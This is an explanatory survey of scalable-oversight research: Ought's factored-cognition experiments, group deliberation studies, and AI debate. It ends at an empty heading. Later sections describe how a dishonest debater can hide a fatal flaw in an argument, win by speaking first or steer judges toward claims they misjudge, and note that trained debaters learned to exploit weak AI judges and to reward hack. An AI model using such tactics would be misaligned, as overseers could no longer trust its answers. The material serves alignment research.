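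If the final answer can be tested, doing so takes less work. However, a failed test shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, and people who each see a small part may struggle to find it.

### The relay experiment

Between September and November 2018, Ought tested whether programmers could solve problems in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, then handed both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematical insight and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The website checks answers automatically, and a relay ended when a player found the right one.

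Ben Goldhaber, who led the experiment, and his colleague Owain Evans later reported that 103 programmers volunteered. The volunteers started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people. They had solved four problems after a total of 48 hours of work. In a December progress report, Ought (2018) gave slightly different figures of 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts over about 47 hours.

Players often spent much of their ten minutes catching up. One recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and sometimes the reading took the whole turn. The same player made the most progress when earlier players had left a self-contained job. On one problem, the job was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which didn't require understanding the rest of the problem.

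The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent almost seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made substantial progress, but one line of the code handled a number's first digit incorrectly, and this bug was still there when the code reached the last player. The program had become too large and complex for anyone to find the bug easily in ten minutes. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001, which still counted as a failure.

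Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare relay with the usual way of working on these problems, and concluded only that relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced. They estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem alone, while the relays averaged 72 minutes per problem. Many relays therefore stopped before a slow individual would have finished, although the organisers had expected relay to take substantially longer.

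The players also differed greatly in skill, and some could not have solved the problems even without the time limit. Most took only a few turns, but people typically needed several before they learned to do work the next player could build on instead of trying to solve as much as possible themselves. Goldhaber said later that he couldn't tell whether the failures came from the choice of problems, the teams, the software or something else.

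The successes are also hard to interpret. A participant told John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Solving a problem that way demonstrates one programmer's talent rather than the value of splitting the work. But on at least one solved problem, Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work.

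The relay was a loose test of factored cognition, because every player could see the whole problem and nobody had to split it. Around the same time, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions in which participants did have to split the problem, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations. In most sessions, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, by building a tree of sub-questions, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that would take one person 5–10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way. If this is elapsed time, the total labour was greater, because several people worked at once.

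The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted, but Ought was confident that they could learn to solve them reliably with more practice and time. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

### From dividing the work to dividing its evaluation

Before March 2019, participants in Ought's experiments split up the work of producing an answer, such as a list of all the nouns in a sentence. Ought then began having experts supply complete answers, and participants split up the work of deciding which was better, such as whether "dog" or "cat" better answered the question about nouns.

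Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. If experts can already answer a question well, there is no need to rebuild that ability from small pieces. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. Splitting questions had also required extremely large trees of sub-questions to produce anything interesting. Finally, a developer training a model that cannot copy people exactly needs to know which of its attempts are better, and examples of good work alone do not show this. The new design was closer to supervising AI, with human experts standing in for the AI system.

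In one version, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, much less than the whole review. Two experts who could read all of it proposed different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a plausible wrong answer. Neither could invent quotations. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions. For each question, a new judge chose between an honest and a malicious reply, and could ask further questions in the same way.

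More than 60 people took part in Ought's experiments, together spending over 150 hours a week, but by October 2019 Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. It had hoped that players would discover good strategies as they tried to win, but many of the strategies they found suited only the rules of the game and the album reviews. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a passage, so Ought started giving the same sub-question to several people and taking a vote.

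The trees also remained too large. One grew for over two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and still didn't produce a final answer. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts agreed on a single path to explore and conceded the other points. If every judge asks three questions and the tree goes five levels deep, the full tree has 363 sub-questions, while a single path has five. But this works only if the chosen path leads to a point where the judge can see that the malicious expert is wrong.

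### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought next tried a simpler task, with short arguments written in advance. It published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Ought (2020) describes the procedure as follows:

1. An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. One example was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations."
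2. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. This applied to false claims as well as true ones.
3. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.
4. Each judge saw one step without the review or the other steps. Some judged how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, and others judged how likely a subclaim was given the quotations.
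5. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their answers by checking whether a chosen percentile reached a chosen threshold. For example, if four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails a 50% threshold. A low percentile gives more influence to judges who doubt the step.

The analysis covered 49 arguments averaging 4.2 steps each, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. For comparison, other judges saw either the main claim alone or the main claim with quotations but no subclaims. For the results in the table, Ought chose the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while ensuring that more than 80% of accepted claims were true. The counts for the two comparison versions include two extra claims.

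| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations, as a single step | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a divided argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about 51% of the time, so the divided arguments did help to separate true claims from false ones. But the splitting itself may not have been the reason. The single-step version, which had no splitting, was almost as accurate, and Ought says its results don't show whether the two versions differ significantly. Judges who connected subclaims to the main claim could also read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 in the single-step version. The clearest benefit came from giving judges evidence, which doesn't depend on dividing the argument.

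Ought also chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, so the reported accuracy is higher than it would be on new claims. It reports three other settings for the divided arguments, with accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%.

The 69% figure came from a setting that used the 1st percentile, which is close to the lowest answer any judge gave, and a threshold of 23%. In effect, one very sceptical judge could veto a whole argument. Each argument received about 32 judgements on average, so a true claim had many chances to fail, and 14 of the 24 true claims did. Longer arguments would make this worse unless the judges also became more reliable.

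Judges disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to be too trusting, and the average judgement on most steps was above 50% even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Strong doubt was more informative. Nine of the false claims had a step on which the 25th percentile of judgements was below 25%, compared with one of the true claims. But 16 of the false claims had no such step, so a rule that relied on strong doubt would have missed most of them.

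Ought examined nine false claims that judges accepted under a more moderate setting. In eight cases, the judges had failed to notice that part of the claim had no support. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Together the subclaims sounded sufficient, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert trying to refute the claim could see the gap but could only supply quotations, and there was no quotation to show that something was missing.

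Short quotations could also mislead when taken out of context. To support a claim that a film was about high-school activists, an expert quoted descriptions of "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The full review makes clear that these are immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence is too scattered to fit into a short rebuttal. True claims could be hard to support for the same reason. One review conveys that a film is good through a long description of the small humiliations its main character endures. No single sentence reveals much about the film's quality, so someone who reads the whole paragraph understands it better than someone who sees a short quotation.

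Some of these faults have obvious fixes, such as letting experts explain their objections in their own words. Fixing others might require much larger trees, with more steps at which judges can make mistakes.

The test had further limits. Ought's employees wrote the claims and arguments, and chose claims that suited the format. Participants often judged more than one step of the same argument, although Ought excluded judgements from people who said this had affected them. No group read each argument in full, so the test cannot show how much more or less accurate splitting was than using one well-informed judge.

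### What became of the programme

Ought wanted to show that accuracy improves as arguments get deeper. It expected trees five levels deep to work reliably for a larger set of claims than trees two levels deep, and it hoped to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. But the experiments were over by the time the report appeared. Ought later said it had finished them at the end of 2019 and had since built Elicit, then a tool for forecasters.

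Evans (2020) summarised the findings for other alignment researchers in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, and described the method as brittle "in its current form". Wei Dai, a regular participant in debates about AI alignment, asked in a comment whether this was the final update and what the end of the experiments implied for the whole approach, but got no reply there.

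In its 2022 question-and-answer session, Ought said that choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as designing the method. When an experiment failed, Ought couldn't tell whether splitting the question was at fault or whether a simpler task would have been a better test. The findings seemed to depend heavily on the task and seemed unlikely to hold up in practical use.

By then Elicit had become a research assistant that used language models to find and summarise academic papers. Ought still considered it a form of factored cognition because it broke research tasks into steps that people could inspect. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had made Elicit a separate company and moved most of its staff there, and that it expected its own operations to be minimal for the next few years. The experiments with people had therefore ended without a decisive result.

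### Do organisations already show that splitting fails?

In a 2022 post, Wentworth argues that nobody needed Ought's experiments to know that people are bad at splitting problems. He labelled the post an uncharitable rant and warned that his considered opinions are usually kinder. He says anyone who has worked at a technology company with more than a dozen employees has seen how hard it is to divide intellectual work. He attributes the difficulty to a shortage of coordination and of people who can connect one specialist's work to another's.

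One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business needs but little about law, and a lawyer has the opposite problem. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a contract expert would usually write a much better contract than the two of them together. People have had strong financial reasons for centuries to solve this problem, yet he sees no good general solution. He reports the same difficulty between product designers and programmers.

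An engineer in the same discussion gave a reason for this. On his teams, the best way to solve a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm, or to realise that the customer's requirements were different from what everyone had assumed. Ten people could design a better device than one, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlapped. He thought the project would collapse if 100 people, each spending a tenth of the time, replaced those ten.

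Factored cognition claims that a group can succeed even if nobody does a large part of the work or understands the whole. Large companies achieve things no individual could, but Wentworth argues that this doesn't establish the claim, because 100 people can outperform one person simply by spending 100 times as many hours. Some tasks can be split the way factored cognition requires, as assembly lines show. But he argues that the approach fails if making AI safe contains even one crucial sub-problem that people can't split without missing something important.

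He also thinks that a large tree could spread persuasive falsehoods even if everyone in it is honest and doing their best. Someone far down the tree might ignore their sub-question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, followed by a compelling argument. If the next person finds it convincing, they pass it up. In a huge tree this would happen many times, and the messages that reached the top would be the ones people were most likely to pass on, whether or not they were true.

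A made-up example shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose everyone in a tree asks three sub-questions and there are ten levels below the top, so 59,049 people work at the bottom. If one in a thousand of them sends up a false alarm, there are 59 false alarms, and each must pass through nine readers to reach the top. Suppose each reader passes on nine especially gripping messages 95% of the time and the other 50 only half the time. On average, about 5.7 of the gripping messages reach the top, but only 0.1 of the others. Majority votes at each level would not help, because most readers find the gripping messages convincing.

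The danger depends on readers being easy to persuade and unable to check what they read. Wentworth thinks people watching for such messages might resist them, and he would be much more optimistic about a group that could run experiments.

### Shared goals, free labour and copied workers

Wei Dai questioned whether evidence from companies applies to the idealised tree of people who consult copies of themselves. Economic theories of why organisations are inefficient mostly assume that their members want different things, so they no longer predict most of the inefficiency if everyone has the same goal. Labour in the idealised tree is also free and unlimited, so slow and laborious coordination need not matter. Dai said he was pretty sceptical of the proposal for other reasons, but he thought Wentworth was too confident given the arguments Wentworth had offered.

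Wentworth answered that goodwill doesn't supply information. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where most wanted the company to succeed, yet coordination problems were still common. Another participant described a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic, where residents spent hours each week negotiating rules about what was safe. They later charged each person for every unit of infection risk they brought home, which made most of the negotiation unnecessary. The residents trusted each other to be honest, but they still needed a price because no one knew how much an activity was worth to someone else. Dai agreed that prices can help in such cases, but replied that getting this information may be less of a problem when labour is free.

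Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave a different reason to expect more from AI systems than from human organisations. A company has to teach its procedures to every employee, so elaborate procedures require a lot of training. If every worker is a copy of the same model, developers can design a sophisticated protocol once and use it everywhere. Wentworth accepted this argument but thought that if success depends on better protocols, proposals should focus on them and researchers should already be testing them on people.

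Shah also argued that copies could form groups far larger than any human bureaucracy. If each worker asks two sub-questions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate a group of roughly 2¹⁰⁰ workers. Wentworth was not persuaded, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and he saw no reason to assume the trend would reverse at enormous sizes.

They also drew different lessons from the relay. Wentworth regarded its failure as exactly what experience with companies would predict. Shah said that he had predicted it too, and reproduced a comment he had written before anyone had played. In it, he said that one hard problem would be nearly impossible to solve in ten-minute turns, as he expected it to take more than 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players. He thought a 45-minute problem would be much more feasible, though perhaps only because the fifth player might ignore the notes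 and work out the answer alone. Since both men expected the failure, it can't show which of them is right about better-organised groups. Shah suspected that the players would have done significantly better with a protocol agreed in advance, though he was not very confident.

Wentworth and Shah each think a small team of copies of himself would do much better than he does alone, but they disagree about what happens when there are many more workers and each sees much less. Using copies removes most of the problem if large organisations are held back by conflicting interests and the effort of teaching procedures. But if the main difficulty is knowing which facts matter to whom, copies will have it too, because a copy that sees only its own sub-question doesn't know what the others have found. The failures in Ought's film test are closer to this second problem, since the judges had no reason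 to mislead anyone but lacked the context to see what was missing.

They also differ over how much splitting has to achieve. Wentworth requires nearly every important problem to be divisible. Shah hopes each group will do at least slightly better than a smaller one, so that training can build on the gain. The relay had no training step, so later players were no more capable than earlier ones.

A more informative test would use a practised team with a shared goal, a well-designed protocol and as many hours as it needed. The problems would have known answers, and the team's results could be compared with those of a small group who saw each problem in full. In 2022, Ought was the only group Wentworth knew of that had done roughly this kind of work.

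## Groups that discuss, and judges who hear both sides

The judges in Ought's film test lacked context because each saw only a fragment of an argument. People who see a whole problem and discuss it can point out what others missed, but they can also mislead each other. The outcome depends largely on whether they can recognise a right answer once someone explains it.

### Problems where the right answer wins the argument

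The Wason card task is a standard test of logical reasoning. It uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are E, K, 4 and 7. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Many people choose E and 4. The right choice is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

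In *Collaborative Reasoning* (Moshman and Geil, 1998), about 9% of people working alone solved the task, compared with 70% of groups that discussed it. Later experiments also found large gaps, with success rates of 9% for individuals and 50% for groups in Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), and 20% and 63% in Mercier and colleagues (2016).

Some of these groups must have worked out the answer together rather than adopting it from a member who already knew it. If each person has a 9% chance of solving the task alone, a group of five has only a 38% chance (1 − 0.91⁵) of containing at least one solver. One member may have seen why the 7 mattered and another why the 4 did not. In a 2014 study of a similar puzzle, Trouche and colleagues found that the exchange of arguments explained the groups' success better than members' confidence did.

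A harder test is whether a group can beat its best member. Laughlin and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, gave people a code in which ten letters stood for the ten digits. On each trial, participants proposed a sum in letters, received the answer in letters, guessed part of the code, and were told whether the guess was correct. For example, if the answer to D + J is HH, then H must be 1 and D and J must add up to 11, because 11 is the only sum of two different digits that repeats a digit.

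Groups of three, four and five solved the code in fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working separately. They also proposed more complex sums, which can reveal more about the code at once. Pairs did no better than two separate people, according to Scientific American, and groups of four or five did no better than groups of three. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) likewise found that groups of three beat the best individuals on arithmetic puzzles with letters in place of digits.

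These results are strong because choosing the best individual afterwards favours the individuals. The comparison also holds the number of people constant, although a trial may take longer when three people have to agree. But the code problems gave groups ideal conditions for settling disagreements, since members could show that a guess was inconsistent with an earlier answer and got feedback after every trial. A panel that assesses an AI system's safety plan may have neither advantage.

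Discussion can also help people estimate quantities, where a correct answer is harder to prove. In *Why groups perform better than individuals at quantitative judgment tasks*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt argue that groups do better because members learn from the discussion and become more accurate themselves, not because the group gives more weight to its best members. In *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Stafford describes an experiment that told some groups to share their first estimates and others to split the question into smaller estimates and calculate the answer. Splitting the question reduced error by about a quarter of a standard deviation. People who used the method alone did not get the same benefit, so it may work better when people can discuss the parts.

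### When discussion makes a group worse

If nobody can show which estimate is right, people may just move towards each other. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked students factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, and let them revise their answers several times. Some saw other people's estimates between rounds, and their answers became more alike, but the group's average didn't become more accurate.

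The identity for squared errors shows how this can happen. Ana, Ben and Chloe estimated ridership at 40, 52 and 70 thousand when it was actually 50 thousand. If each moves halfway towards their average of 54, their estimates become 47, 53 and 62. The average of their squared errors falls from 168 to 54, but their average estimate is still 54, so its squared error stays at 16.

Seeing others' estimates may therefore help individuals even if it does not help a supervisor who averages the estimates. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, participants who guessed proportions had a median error of 11.9 on a scale of 100 in the first round. After they saw other people's answers, the error fell to 10.0 and then 9.8. The supervisor may even lose wide disagreement as a warning. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out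 that a crowd with a shared bias can converge on a value far from the truth and appear to genuinely agree.

The average itself moves when some people have more influence than others. If Ana and Ben both move halfway towards Chloe, the average rises to 62 and its error grows from 4 to 12. If Ana and Chloe move halfway towards Ben instead, the average is 53 and the error falls to 3. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends on both how concentrated it is and how the first estimates are distributed. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether social influence helps crowds.

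Groups can also fail to share what their members know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four to choose among three candidates for student president. When everyone read all the information, most groups chose the candidate whom the researchers had designed to be the best. When the researchers scattered that candidate's good points among the members, most groups chose someone else, although the members of each group together had all the information.

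Part of the reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four members know will come up 76% of the time, but a fact that only one of them knows will come up 30% of the time. Members also arrive with opinions based on the facts they all know, so they have little reason to look for others. This weakens the case for a panel of specialists, whose value lies in each knowing something the rest do not.

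### Many small discussions

A supervisor who averages the answers of separate groups can get some of the benefits of discussion without letting one mistake spread to everybody. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017; journal version 2018), Navajas and colleagues asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers.

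The groups never heard each other, so a persuasive person could mislead four others at most. Averaging across groups could still cancel some of their errors. Within each group, people could explain how they reached their estimates and drop the implausible ones. Discussion could therefore reduce errors that people shared, which averaging thousands of separate answers could not do.

Navajas and colleagues limit their claim to questions where people can easily judge whether the group's answer is correct and nobody has a reason to vote strategically. Supervision of AI can violate both conditions, especially if the AI supplies the arguments.

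### Why a lie might be easier to refute than to defend

Debate is a procedure in which two sides argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge decides. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to oversee AI. Two equally capable AI systems argue, a person picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won. The hope is that telling the truth will be the best way to win.

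Elizabeth Barnes, who ran early experiments on debate, compared it with iterated amplification on the podcast AXRP (2021). In debate, two models might each propose a travel destination and criticise the other's proposal, rather than answer parts of the question as they would in amplification. Suppose one says that Lisbon is the cheapest option and the other disagrees. The first must defend its figures for flights, hotels and food, while the second needs to find only one that is wrong. If it disputes the hotel price, the judge can check one hotel listing and ignore the rest of the budget.

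Debate, like Ought's single-path rule, can make a huge argument manageable, because the judge has to check only the claim where the dispute ends. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power could settle every problem in the class PSPACE. This class includes questions about who would win certain long games, where a proof has to cover every possible reply to every move. Without debate, such a judge could check only problems whose answers have short proofs, the class called NP.

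Real debaters can also win by exploiting the rules, for example by using an ambiguous word and settling on its meaning only after hearing the objection. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on how non-experts could get correct answers from experts, introduced cross-examination as a remedy. A debater can question a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later arguments and so cannot adjust its definition to fit them.

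Researchers measure debate's success by how often judges choose the correct answer. One baseline is the judge's accuracy without any arguments. Another is consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is right only half the time, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on human feedback, where a rater sees one persuasive answer with no opposing argument.

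Earlier studies with human judges gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) let human debaters quote from a story that the judge could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in a similar setting in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They reported 88% accuracy for human judges, compared with 60% for people who saw neither the story nor any arguments. In both successful studies, the debaters had information the judge lacked and could support their claims with quotations.

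### Human judges in 2026

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair was about US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which constrained an existing market. The false statement was that it funded exploratory research and then decided the idea was not viable.

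Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Each debater wrote three turns of up to 100 words, and the rules forbade conceding. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side cited Concorde's commercial flights, and the other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

The judges were 507 people recruited online. Each first said which of two general claims they believed, such as whether anyone had ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. About half began with the false belief. They then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The researchers told them not to look anything up. One set of judges answered a different question from the one in the debate, to test whether what they learned carried over to a related subject.

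| Procedure | Right at the start | Right after the arguments | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| One judge, debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| People who then discussed it in groups | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People who then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
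| Vote of three people, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

After correction for the number of tests, the gains from debate were statistically significant for single judges and for both kinds of vote (p = 0.028 for each). The other changes were not significant.

The 92 single judges who read a debate on their own question had started with unusually low accuracy, at 41.3%. People who know nothing and guess again will drift back towards 50%, so part of the gain may have had nothing to do with the arguments. But guessing probably doesn't explain all of the gain. Of the 54 judges who started with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 (11%) who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. If people had just been guessing again, these rates should have been similar.

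The final accuracy of 57.6% is less encouraging than the improvement. With 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Final accuracy was 9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but the interval for that difference runs from roughly −6 to +24 points. Debate moved many people away from a mistaken belief but did not make them reliable. Those who began with the false general belief were still right only 44% of the time.

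People's confidence helped show which of their verdicts to trust. Those who had read a debate on their own question, including those who later discussed it, were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A supervisor could accept these high-confidence verdicts and send the rest for further checking, although only 28% of the judgements met the threshold. Hearing only one side, as in consultancy, could make a supervisor much more confident without improving their judgement. Consultancy raised confidence the most, from 57 to 73, while accuracy fell slightly.

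### Did a panel beat one judge?

Carro and colleagues report no direct test of whether a panel of people beats a single human judge. Their significant voting results compare the same panels before and after the debate, so they show that debate helped the panels, but not that panels did better than individuals.

The votes came from 72 groups of three that the researchers formed afterwards from people who had read the same debate. In the experiments these people came from, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, and the groups' votes were right 62.5% of the time. Voting may well have helped by a few points, but with only 72 groups, the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 74%, which is far too wide to establish such a small gain. Weighting votes by confidence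 gave slightly higher accuracy, with the same uncertainty.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In the human groups, two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes in a chat room with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. About 5% switched to the right answer and slightly more switched away from it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Unlike groups solving the card task, they could not prove an answer to each other, because everyone had read the same arguments and nobody could check the facts.

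In the mixed groups, each person joined two AI models, each assigned to argue for one of the two statements. People's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% during the discussion, but this increase was not significant either. The models also gave people little new information, because they repeated the disagreement between the two debaters.

### Why AI judges gained less

Debate also had mixed effects when AI models acted as single judges. When the models were not assigned a belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had less to learn from the debate.

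The order of the arguments could also sway smaller models. Gemma-3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. This is a serious weakness in a supervisor, because a debater could win by speaking first.

The researchers wrote both statements in each pair themselves, as short factual claims, and did not have domain experts verify them. Judging a long research plan might be much harder. The debaters also weren't trained against these judges. In actual training, they would have many chances to discover what persuades a judge, whether or not it is true. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that training with a weaker AI judge improved answers to mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found that training through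 debate led to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) than a standard method that uses AI feedback.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The case for debate assumes that an honest debater who knows an argument is wrong can show where it fails. But in experiments with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate (*Debate update*, 2020). They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had no solution to it and thought it might limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

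For example, a fast test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. Suppose Alice dishonestly claims that such a number is prime, and the judge understands division but not the test. Alice splits about a million possible factors into two halves and says that neither half contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that she is wrong, but he doesn't know which half to challenge. Alice splits whichever half he challenges in the same way, so he must choose correctly about 20 times in a row to reach a single factor that the judge can check. If only one of the candidates is a factor, his chance of success is about one in a million.

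Bob could tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say this about any long and correct argument, and the judge couldn't tell the difference. If the judge believes him, debate rejects many true answers, and if the judge doesn't, Alice can win with false ones. More capable debaters don't automatically help, because a more capable Alice can build arguments with flaws that are harder to find.

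### Putting the burden on the prover

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a different division of labour. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

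In the example, Bob can say that each half has a 50% chance of containing no factor. This fits his knowledge that the number is not prime, and he does not have to guess where the factor is. Alice must show that one of his estimates is wrong. If she does not know where the factor is either, she can only guess. The protocol therefore stops her from winning merely because Bob cannot find the flaw.

If Alice knows where the factor is, she can successfully challenge Bob's estimate of 50%. The result therefore assumes that Bob has enough computing power to learn any pattern Alice could use against him. It doesn't guarantee that ordinary training would produce an estimator this capable.

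For a correct argument to win, the protocol also needs stability, meaning the conclusion must not depend on very small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. A long argument may fail this condition because small errors compound. If it has 100 independent steps, Bob could underestimate the probability of each by less than one percentage point and wrongly reject the conclusion, and Alice could not point to any estimate that was clearly wrong.

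Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability for usefulness but not for safety. Without it, an honest estimator can still defeat any incorrect argument, but an honest prover may be unable to establish some correct ones. A supervisor might accept this limitation when deciding whether to let an AI system take a dangerous action, since wrongly rejecting a plan usually does less harm than wrongly approving one. The limitation would be more serious if most useful arguments about AI safety were unstable, because the supervisor would then have few answers to act on.

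Alignment researchers disagreed online about how much difference the result makes. One admired the proof but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether hidden flaws threaten methods that split questions. Another replied that the problem now seemed to affect only the ability to establish correct answers, and asked whether the remaining worry was that the honest estimator would need too much computing power in practice.

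Even a perfect estimator needs a judge who gets the final small claims right. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that dishonest debaters could win by steering the debate towards claims on which the judge makes systematic errors. They suggest diverse juries as a possible defence, since people with different weaknesses are less likely to fall for the same false claim. Carro and colleagues did not test this defence properly, because their debaters argued for fixed statements and could not search for the claims most likely to fool the panel.

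## Adding AI to the group of judges

In debate, a person usually gives the verdict, even when AI systems supply the arguments. But AI models can give verdicts too, and on many checking tasks they are now more accurate than people recruited online. In the forecasting tournaments and in Ought's experiments, the extra judgement came from more people. If most of it comes from AI instead, a supervisor has to ask whether including people still makes the verdicts more accurate.

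Complementarity means that human and AI judgements combined are more accurate than either alone. A supervisor can aim for it by collecting separate verdicts from people and an AI model and choosing between them, or by giving people an AI assistant before they decide. Either way, people must be right on some items that the AI gets wrong.

### The ceiling on what people can add

The study by Shi and colleagues shows how to calculate the most that people could contribute. The table divides the study's 3,957 items by whether Sonnet was right and whether the vote of three unaided raters was right.

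| | Raters right | Raters wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 49.8% | 15.5% | 65.3% |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| Total | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |

A supervisor who always knew whom to trust would fail only when both were wrong, and so would be right on 78.0% of the items. In general:

ceiling = share the AI gets right + share the AI gets wrong and people get right

Here people could add at most 12.7 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, they could add up to 34.7% × 62.5%, or 21.7 points. The actual limit is lower because people tend to get the same items wrong as the AI.

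A high ceiling doesn't prove that people know anything useful. Suppose an AI model answers 65% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers by tossing a coin. The person will be right on half of the AI's mistakes, so the ceiling is 17.5 points above the AI's accuracy. But no supervisor could gain any of those points, because nothing indicates which of the person's guesses are right.

Shi and colleagues also compared people with a second AI model as a source of corrections. On items set aside for testing, pairing people with either Sonnet or Google's Gemini gave a ceiling of 78–79%, while pairing the two models with each other gave 74.9%. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. People were therefore the better source of corrections in principle, but a supervisor would still have to know when to accept them.

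### Routing by confidence

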